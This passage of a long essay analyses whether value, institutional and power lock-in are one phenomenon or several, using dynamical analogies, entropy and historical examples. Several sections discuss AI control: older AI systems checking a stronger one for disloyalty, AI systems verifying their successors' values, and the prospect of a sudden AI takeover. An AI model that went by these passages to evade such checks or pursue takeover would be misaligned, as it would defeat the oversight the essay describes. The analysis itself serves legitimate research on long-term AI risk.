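| 3.2 | Alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80 | Cycle | Boom and bust |
| 3.9 | Varies irregularly, but stays between about 0.095 and 0.975 | Bounded region | Open-ended growth towards one end |

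The last match needs a qualification. The wealth of the second temple society has no upper limit, but how people use it stays within bounds. For example, the share that goes to temples might vary between 90 and 100 percent forever.

When r is 3.9, the population is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start become large ones. If the populations of two lakes start one part in a million apart, they will typically be quite different after about thirty years. Tarsney raises the possibility that human societies are chaotic in the features that determine the long-term effects of our actions. We might then be unable to influence the far future predictably, because we can't measure the present precisely enough. But a system can be chaotic within a region and still be locked in to that region. Even when we can't predict the exact number of fish, we know that it will stay above 9 percent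 of the maximum.

### Choosing the level of description

Even the frozen society changes in its details, since masons are born and die. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this by imagining a space of all the fully detailed states the world could be in at one moment, with history as a path through it. They define a persistent state as a set of these states that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters.

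Both temple societies are in persistent states by this definition, but the second moves among a much larger set of states. As with boom and bust, whether something is locked in depends on how it is described. "They build temples" will always be true of the second society, even though it stopped building in stone long ago.

A claim of lock-in is trivial if its region is too large. "People will want something," for example, rules out almost nothing. Someone who already knows which path history took can also always draw a boundary around it. A claim should therefore specify the region in advance, and the region should exclude outcomes that once had a real chance, as the uncertainty definition requires. If temples originally had a 2 percent chance of becoming society's permanent goal, locking in that goal rules out outcomes that together had a 98 percent chance.

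A region can meet both requirements without being worth aiming for. Suppose a spacefaring civilisation lasts for a trillion years, but spends half of that time in good ages worth 100 a year and half in bad ages worth −100. Its expected value would be zero, the same as empty space. Greaves and MacAskill's case for influencing the far future therefore requires a choice between persistent states that differ significantly in value.

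### The cost of standing still

A society that halts all change avoids new dilemmas that its old values can't settle, and it is easier to police. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if an institution never improves its AI technology, the systems that test for disloyalty will always be at least as capable as the ones they test. An institution that wants better AI might have to improve it in small steps, with several older systems checking each decision of a slightly stronger one.

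A stagnant society could survive on Earth for millions of years, but if it stops developing too early, it can never leave. If it dies out after a billion years when it could have lasted a trillion, it loses 99.9 percent of its possible lifespan.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a society could survive the end of the Earth by settling a few nearby solar systems, which could be close enough to exchange messages within a few years. The society would therefore not have to keep inventing forever. It could develop the means to travel there and then stop changing, but it would have to keep its values the same until then.

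Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, doubted in a comment on *AGI and Lock-in* that a society could stop philosophy while technology advanced, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions, such as how to use them safely. Dai also thought the expected loss of value from lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was feasible. For example, the only workable method might give up 99 percent of the universe's potential value.

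### The flawed argument

Dai's main objection was about societies that keep thinking. Suppose a civilisation has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus pain. It makes "hedonium", a hypothetical material designed to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. One of its AI systems then discovers an apparently convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a reasoning flaw widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the new design is really optimised for something else.

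If the new design would produce no pleasure when the argument is wrong, a civilisation that maximises expected pleasure will switch to it as soon as it thinks the argument is more likely right than wrong. A majority vote would not prevent the mistake if all the voters shared the flaw, and a stored copy of the original system would not help if it had the same flaw.

The civilisation could try to block dangerous arguments, but Dai was not sure how to design a filter that reliably caught them all. It could also make its goal more specific by maximising hedonium of the existing design. But that design might already be poor, and a different bad argument could still mislead the civilisation about how to get more of it.

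Lukas Finnveden, lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, broadly agreed. He replied that the paper claimed only that a civilisation could remove other sources of instability, and that it was an open question whether the civilisation would reason correctly. A civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilisations that aimed to be correct would probably succeed, because it is hard to stay wrong permanently with open minds and unlimited time. He was more pessimistic about civilisations attached to their current views. He thought a filter might work if it was "unreasonably conservative" and let no AI system do anything resembling philosophy, but that this seemed like a bad idea.

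Finnveden's point about time is strong, because a civilisation that expects to last a trillion years could spend a million years checking the new design and lose only one millionth of its future. But the extra time helps only if somebody can eventually notice the flaw. Dai hopes that people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems without such flaws. In a later interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether this understanding has to come first.

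In comments on Paul Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one person guessed that failures to deliberate correctly would eliminate more than half of the future's potential value, while another guessed about 20 percent.

### Did its values change?

If the AI systems would switch back after learning about the flaw, only their beliefs had changed. They still valued pleasure for its own sake but were wrong about how to produce it. The civilisation's values would then have stayed locked in even though the pleasure disappeared, so locking in a goal does not guarantee that anyone will achieve it.

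The argument might instead change what the systems mean by "pleasure", so that they use the word for whatever the new design produces. *AGI and Lock-in* calls this kind of drift especially hard to handle, because most goals are defined using other concepts whose meanings could shift. If the systems would keep the new design even after they understood exactly how the argument had misled them, it is more accurate to say that their values changed.

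Evidence could still correct the first civilisation but not the second. An outsider might see no difference between them, since both would fill space with the same useless material.

### Values that contain their own recipe for revision

Some values call for their own revision. A permanent commitment to settle moral questions by open debate, for example, locks in the method for revising moral views, while the views themselves can keep changing. The method determines how much else is locked in.

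Suppose a constitution requires each generation to move halfway from its parents' moral views towards those of the founders. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of any original disagreement with the founders remains, so the rule leads to a fixed point. If each generation must instead reverse its parents' main policy, the result is a cycle. Open debate is more like a bounded region, possibly a very large one.

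It also matters whether people can change the rules of debate. If a majority can vote to end open debate, one vote could lock in whatever view was popular at the time. If nobody can change the rules, people are stuck with the founders' idea of good reasoning, even if someone finds a flaw in it.

A commitment that looks permissive may also become restrictive over time. Forethought suggests that the world might at first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could then lead inevitably to more thorough lock-in.

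### Perfect delegation

Dynamic lock-in can happen without a ruler or a shared goal. Suppose AI systems run the whole economy and each generation designs a more capable one. Under perfect delegation, every system can make its successors share its values exactly. If systems whose goal is to build temples start with 60 percent of all resources and systems whose goal is to grow forests start with 40 percent, those shares could last through thousands of generations. Every machine and company would change, but the original mix of values would still determine their purposes.

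Hanson wrote in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that, of the scenarios MacAskill had mentioned, only a sudden takeoff by one AI system seemed remotely able to keep values stable. Perfect delegation is a possible answer because it would not need one system to take over.

But it would require that no set of values gave its holders a lasting advantage. This condition may seem plausible, because a sophisticated enough system that wants forests can see that it should gain resources first and plant the forests later. It can therefore adopt the same strategy as a system that cares only about power.

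This argument is weak because making sure a successor has the right values may take a lot of resources, and a system that would accept any successor in power can skip the checks. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. The careless group doubles its resources every year, while checking slows the careful group's growth to 80 percent a year. The careful group's share of the total falls from half to about 26 percent after ten years and to about 0.5 percent after fifty.

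Checking might take little effort once a system has worked out a reliable method that its successors can reuse. If it took almost no effort after ten years, the careful group would keep its 26 percent from then on. The mix of values would be locked in, though it would differ from the original mix. But each more capable design might need a new method of checking, in which case the effort could continue indefinitely.

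Protecting stored values against damage also takes extra storage. In reply to a commenter called Trammell, Finnveden estimated that using 25 times as much space would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years with a probability above 99.9 percent. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that used 96 percent of its storage for spare copies would be at a disadvantage against rivals. Finnveden replied that the burden would be small if the civilisation protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

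In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values are inherently at a disadvantage in competition. If careful systems are always at a disadvantage, perfect delegation will fail and values will keep changing. Even then, a willingness to hand power to successors without checking their values might persist, because the systems that had it would come to dominate.

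## Is lock-in one phenomenon or several?

A habit of handing power to unchecked successors can lock in, and so can a keyboard layout, a constitution, a faith or a family's hold on a throne. Three premises would support the view that these are all examples of one phenomenon:

1. **They share a structure.** Many long-run outcomes are possible beforehand and only a few afterwards.
2. **They share causes.** Ageing, invasion, revolt and new technology have kept values, institutions and rulers from lasting, so removing these sources of change would help all three to last.
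3. **They call for the same responses.** Measures that prevent one kind of lock-in, such as delaying irreversible decisions, would also prevent the others.

If all three premises were true, someone who understood one kind of lock-in would already know most of what matters about the rest.

### A shared structure

The premise about structure is the easiest to defend. The uncertainty definition applies to any important feature of the future, and entropy measures the fall in uncertainty in the same units whether the feature is a faith or a border. *What is lock-in?*, which sets out Formation Research's terms, also uses one definition for any feature of the world.

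But this structure is so general that it explains very little. We can use the same arithmetic to measure falls in prices, temperatures and birth rates, but these falls have different causes. In the same way, we can know that few futures remain possible without knowing whether the cause is a police force, a technical standard or a shared conviction.

People also use "lock-in" for cases that lack the structure. *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2022) reviews the term's use across disciplines, including research on "carbon lock-in", the dependence of economies on fossil fuels. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in strictly, as a past choice that makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible, but then describes regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental effects as "governance lock-in". Regulators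 could widen that focus next year, so the example does not meet the study's own definition.

### Shared causes

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill sorts the causes of persistent path-dependence into two groups. Some give people more control over the future: institutions that AGI enforces, immortality, the design of new beings, and the ability to edit one's own mind. Others reduce disruption: technological maturity, a global concentration of power, and defences that attackers cannot overcome.

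Some of these causes could produce several kinds of lock-in together. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI system to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army, and the regime might have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders interfered. Both the ruler and his values would have stayed the same. However, the regime might be less stable than this suggests, because Stalin wanted to be in charge himself and each copy might see the others as rivals.

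Other causes directly affect only one kind. If parents design their children to share their morals, values may lock in while governments keep falling. If nobody can conquer anyone else's star system, the distribution of power locks in, but the owners can still change their minds about everything else.

Economists study yet another set of causes. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) explains how self-reinforcing mechanisms can lead an organisation into lock-in over three stages, and examines how organisations break out. This account works well when each choice makes the next similar choice more attractive, as with typewriters. An AGI system that enforces a constitution needs no such reinforcement. It would go on enforcing the constitution even if people had more to gain each year from replacing it.

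It is also risky to apply an explanation of one kind of lock-in to another. *Options for moving beyond the canonical model of regional path dependence* warns economic geographers not to assume too quickly that regional economies change through the processes other researchers had described for institutions. The same caution applies to kinds of lock-in. A legislature can add a new clause to an old law, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a family's control of an army.

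Even if every kind of lock-in had the same trigger, their effects could still differ and require different responses. Someone who thinks lock-in is one phenomenon could argue that advanced AI might trigger every kind at about the same time. MacAskill expects AGI to compress many of the relevant inventions into a few years or decades.

### Shared responses

Some measures would help against every kind of lock-in. If people put off irreversible decisions for a century, values, institutions and the distribution of power would probably all stay open to change for longer, although someone would have to enforce the delay.

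Many measures prevent one kind of lock-in by creating another. A country that fears a permanent ruler might limit presidents to two terms and forbid amending that limit. This uses institutional lock-in to prevent power lock-in. An agreement that gave each of a thousand groups its own well-defended stars would stop any of them from ruling the rest, but it would also fix each group's share of power.

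Surveillance creates a similar conflict. Forethought points out that rapid AI progress might make biological weapons widely accessible, which would give governments a good reason to watch people closely. The same surveillance could help those governments stay in power. Since human extinction also counts as lock-in, surveillance would reduce the risk of one kind of lock-in while increasing the risk of another. The premise about responses is therefore mostly false, and people campaigning against "lock-in" in general would have to decide which kind they were willing to risk.

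### Freezing one thing at a time

Value lock-in, institutional lock-in and power lock-in are distinct phenomena because they don't always occur together. The table gives an example of each way one can occur without another.

| Stays the same | Changes | Example | Weakness of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Institutions and power | Nearly all of Egypt's rulers since the seventh century have been Muslim, under caliphs, sultans, kings and presidents | Rulers with the same faith pursued very different goals |
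| Institutions | Values and power | The US Constitution has given every state two senators since 1789, while slavery ended and women won the vote | This is one rule, not a whole system |
| Power | Values and institutions | The Tudors ruled England for 118 years, while it went from Catholic to Protestant, back again, and then to Protestant once more | The monarchy itself also survived |
| Values and institutions | Power | Hypothetical: parents design their children to love a constitution that fills every office by lottery | The lottery keeps the distribution of power the same |
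| Values and power | Institutions | Southern planters lost slavery but found other ways to keep black labour cheap | Their dominance ended after about a century |
| Institutions and power | Values | Hypothetical: an immortal council rules under fixed laws and comes to care about animals | The council must never want to give up power |

The historical examples show that these features can persist separately, but not that any of them was locked in. The Tudor line, for instance, ended when Elizabeth I died without children.

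For some of the rows, it is hard to find a case of true lock-in. Freezing all of a society's institutions while leaving power free to move would be difficult, because institutions assign offices and votes. Even the rule that gives every state equal representation in the Senate gives Wyoming more than sixty times as many senators per person as California. And if nobody could ever change a constitution, the lack of any power over constitutional questions would be permanent too.

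It is also hard to freeze power while letting every value change. A permanent ruler can change religion, but a ruler who came to believe in democracy might abdicate, so at least the wish to rule has to last. Freezing values without freezing power is probably hardest. If power can pass to anyone, everyone who might gain it must hold the same values. No historical society has come close to this, although a society that designed all its children might.

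Any one of values, institutions and power can therefore be locked in while the other two change, as long as at least a small part of those two stays fixed.

### Does one kind bring the others?

Two kinds of lock-in can be distinct and still tend to occur together. Suppose that factions A and B are equally likely to win permanent power, and that A would have a 90 percent chance of imposing a creed and B a 10 percent chance. Before the contest, the creed has an even chance of being imposed, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Once either faction has won, 0.47 bits remain. Power lock-in has therefore removed 53 percent of the uncertainty about values. If both factions had been equally likely to impose the creed, power lock-in would have removed none.

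This calculation does not show what caused what. Someone who learned only that the creed had won could be 90 percent sure that A was in power, but A might have won power because the creed was popular.

Rulers have often tried to use their power to make their values last, and Forethought quotes examples from *What We Owe the Future*. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I made attendance at Catholic Mass compulsory and sent Protestants to the stake, but her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. Power was enough to destroy a small sect permanently, but it did not let Mary keep her own creed in place under her successor.

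MacAskill also suggests that a group with temporary power might at first only make sure that it stays in power, and later lock in specific laws. This seems plausible for a group whose members distrust one another, because fixed laws would stop any one of them from taking everything. It is less clear for a single secure ruler, who can get the same policies by giving orders and would lose some freedom by making a law permanent. Mortal rulers can use laws to bind their successors, but an immortal ruler might never have any. Immortality could therefore make power lock-in more likely and weaken its link to institutional lock-in.

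Strong values can also lead people to seek permanent power. MacAskill points out that someone who could lock in their values might think it morally reckless not to, since a fascist regime might otherwise take over. A reader's comment on *What is lock-in?* describes a less direct route to such power. If AI developers assume that human preferences are fixed and discoverable, they may build systems that carry out those preferences and give ordinary people no way to ask for changes. The commenter sees this as a way for the leaders of AI companies to keep their position without formal political authority.

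### The Founders' constitution

MacAskill's example of the US Founding Fathers begins with an institution, the constitution, which helped liberal values to last. Those values became more influential as the country grew more powerful. MacAskill says only that it "even seems possible" that the United States will win the race to superintelligence and spread those values worldwide, and that the Founders will thereby have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have preferred.

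In this example, institutions helped to preserve values, and the country's growing power may spread those values further. But the Founders' families have no special power today, nor do the Founders themselves, and the people who would decide what AGI enforces have no connection to them.

It is uncertain how much the Constitution contributed. Britain is a liberal democracy with no single written constitution, while several Latin American countries copied much of the US Constitution and soon returned to centralised rule. The Constitution also protected slavery at first, so later Americans had to reject parts of it to extend liberal values to everyone.

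The later steps are uncertain too. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 50 percent chance of winning the race, that it then has a 40 percent chance of setting up worldwide institutions that AGI enforces, and that these have a 50 percent chance of resting on the Founders' ideas. The chance of the whole sequence is 10 percent. If similar institutions would have had a 6 percent chance without the Constitution, the Founders added only four percentage points. That could still matter enormously, but it is far too small an effect to count as lock-in. Under the uncertainty definition, lock-in would happen when AGI began to enforce the institutions, or when that became almost certain. It did not happen in the eighteenth century, because an informed observer then would have thought many other outcomes possible.

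The links that begin with power seem the most dependable, because a secure ruler can also lock in values and laws. But the ruler may choose not to, and a change in institutions can leave power with the same people, as when landowners offset a democratic reform by spending more on influence.

### Is the question too vague to answer?

In an online exchange around the end of 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more basic criticism. He thought that whether the values that rule the future will be locked in would probably have an answer that is a very atypical example of either "yes" or "no". That would make the concept "too vague for the question to be meaningful".

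Ngo compared lock-in with extinction. Even extinction, which sounds much easier to define, has unclear cases, such as humans all uploading their minds to computers or changing their genes so much that they are no longer recognisably human. Perhaps almost everything that matters depends on such cases, and Ngo thought this was far more likely for an abstract concept like lock-in.

Ngo also called the concepts people use to discuss the long-term future "thin", for two reasons. Their definitions may be unclear, and even a well-defined concept can be useless. For example, a personality test can score people on a dozen scales, but the scores might have no connection to anything else we know about how people think. Good concepts, such as evolutionary fitness, work together to produce explanations and predictions. Ngo thought this helped explain why most work on the long-term future has been about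 preventing AI takeover, which has a richer set of concepts. Even so, Ngo did not consider the thin concepts worthless.

The other person in the exchange agreed that better concepts than lock-in would be useful, but objected to the wider argument. They said Ngo tended to assume, without showing it, that borderline cases were the important ones. In most traditional stories about AI risk, everyone literally dies, which is not a borderline case. They also argued that people can identify a serious problem before they have the concepts to solve it. Someone can explain the danger of AI takeover in a few ordinary sentences, even though technical work on it needs new ideas. They added that a person can have good reason to act on a danger without being 90 percent sure of it.

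Ngo replied that the extinction example was meant only to show what was possible, but saw a smaller gap between identifying a problem and solving it, because a consideration that nobody has thought of can reverse a conclusion about what is good or bad. For instance, many people accept that the AI safety movement may have sped up AI development, yet hardly anyone is working out how to avoid similar mistakes.

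The criticism is more damaging if the unclear cases are likely, and nobody has good evidence about how likely they are. Ngo thinks they make up more than half of the probability, in which case the chance of value lock-in can differ by more than 50 percentage points depending on how one classifies them, compared with at most 10 points if they make up a tenth.

Asking a more specific question helps with some unclear cases. Suppose that in 10,000 years all minds share a fixed dislike of cruelty but argue freely about everything else. We could then say that the dislike of cruelty is locked in, even though there is no good answer to whether values in general are. This helps less if the minds merge and divide every day, since it may then be unclear what counts as a powerful actor. Ngo's criticism is therefore strong against forecasts about "lock-in" in general but much weaker against a warning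 that one dictator might rule the world and enforce one creed. People can recognise that danger with a rough concept, just as they could recognise a plague before they knew about bacteria.

### Four verdicts

There are four main options for using the word "lock-in". Each would require something different from someone who claims, for example, that the first country to build AGI will cause lock-in.

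| Verdict | What the claim must specify | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A single kind | How far lock-in has gone | Apply one measure, such as entropy, to every case |
| A family of related cases | Which feature locks in, and whether it would bring others with it | Look for separate evidence about each feature and each link |
| A label for several mechanisms | What would keep the feature fixed | Test whether that mechanism is present and strong enough |
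| A word to replace with "persistent path-dependence" | How the event changes the expected value of the distant future | Compare the futures that are likely with and without the event |

There is good reason to think lock-in is several phenomena. If it were one, evidence about one case would bear directly on the others. But an experiment in which people left an inferior platform would be only weak evidence that people could leave a bad regime, because those under the regime may face an army.

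Treating "lock-in" as a label for several mechanisms makes claims about it easier to test. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* focuses on one mechanism, the feedback between people and AI systems, and proposes a loss of diversity as an observable sign of it. That sign is useful only for mechanisms of that type, since a regime could enforce one creed while its population's private opinions became more diverse. Hila argues that several causes can act together to keep a bad social norm in place. If so, testing for one cause at a time might miss the combination. Knowing the mechanism also isn't enough to predict what it will preserve, since an AGI system could enforce almost any constitution.

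One advantage of replacing the word is that nobody has to decide whether an effect is large enough to count as lock-in. Jedlička gives the example of AI developers choosing whether to publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama, or to offer the models only through their own services. These decisions are already shaping how people adopt and govern AI, and one can ask whether they will affect the distant future without claiming that they have locked anything in. But a claim about expected value is very hard to check, and it depends on the moral views of whoever makes it. Replacing the word would also remove a useful distinction. *Expert Assessment* treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, and a constitution that nobody can change needs a stronger description than one whose effects happen to last.

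The evidence best fits the view that value, institutional and power lock-in are a family of related phenomena. They share a broad structure and some causes, and each requires part of the others to stay fixed, but they often need different remedies. The lock-in of a keyboard layout is at most distantly related, because a layout can last without anyone defending it. On this view, someone who warns that a dictator will lock in a country's values has to argue both that the dictator will stay in power and that the values will stay fixed during their rule. The Tudors, for example, kept the throne for more than a century, but their subjects had to change religion several times in that period.
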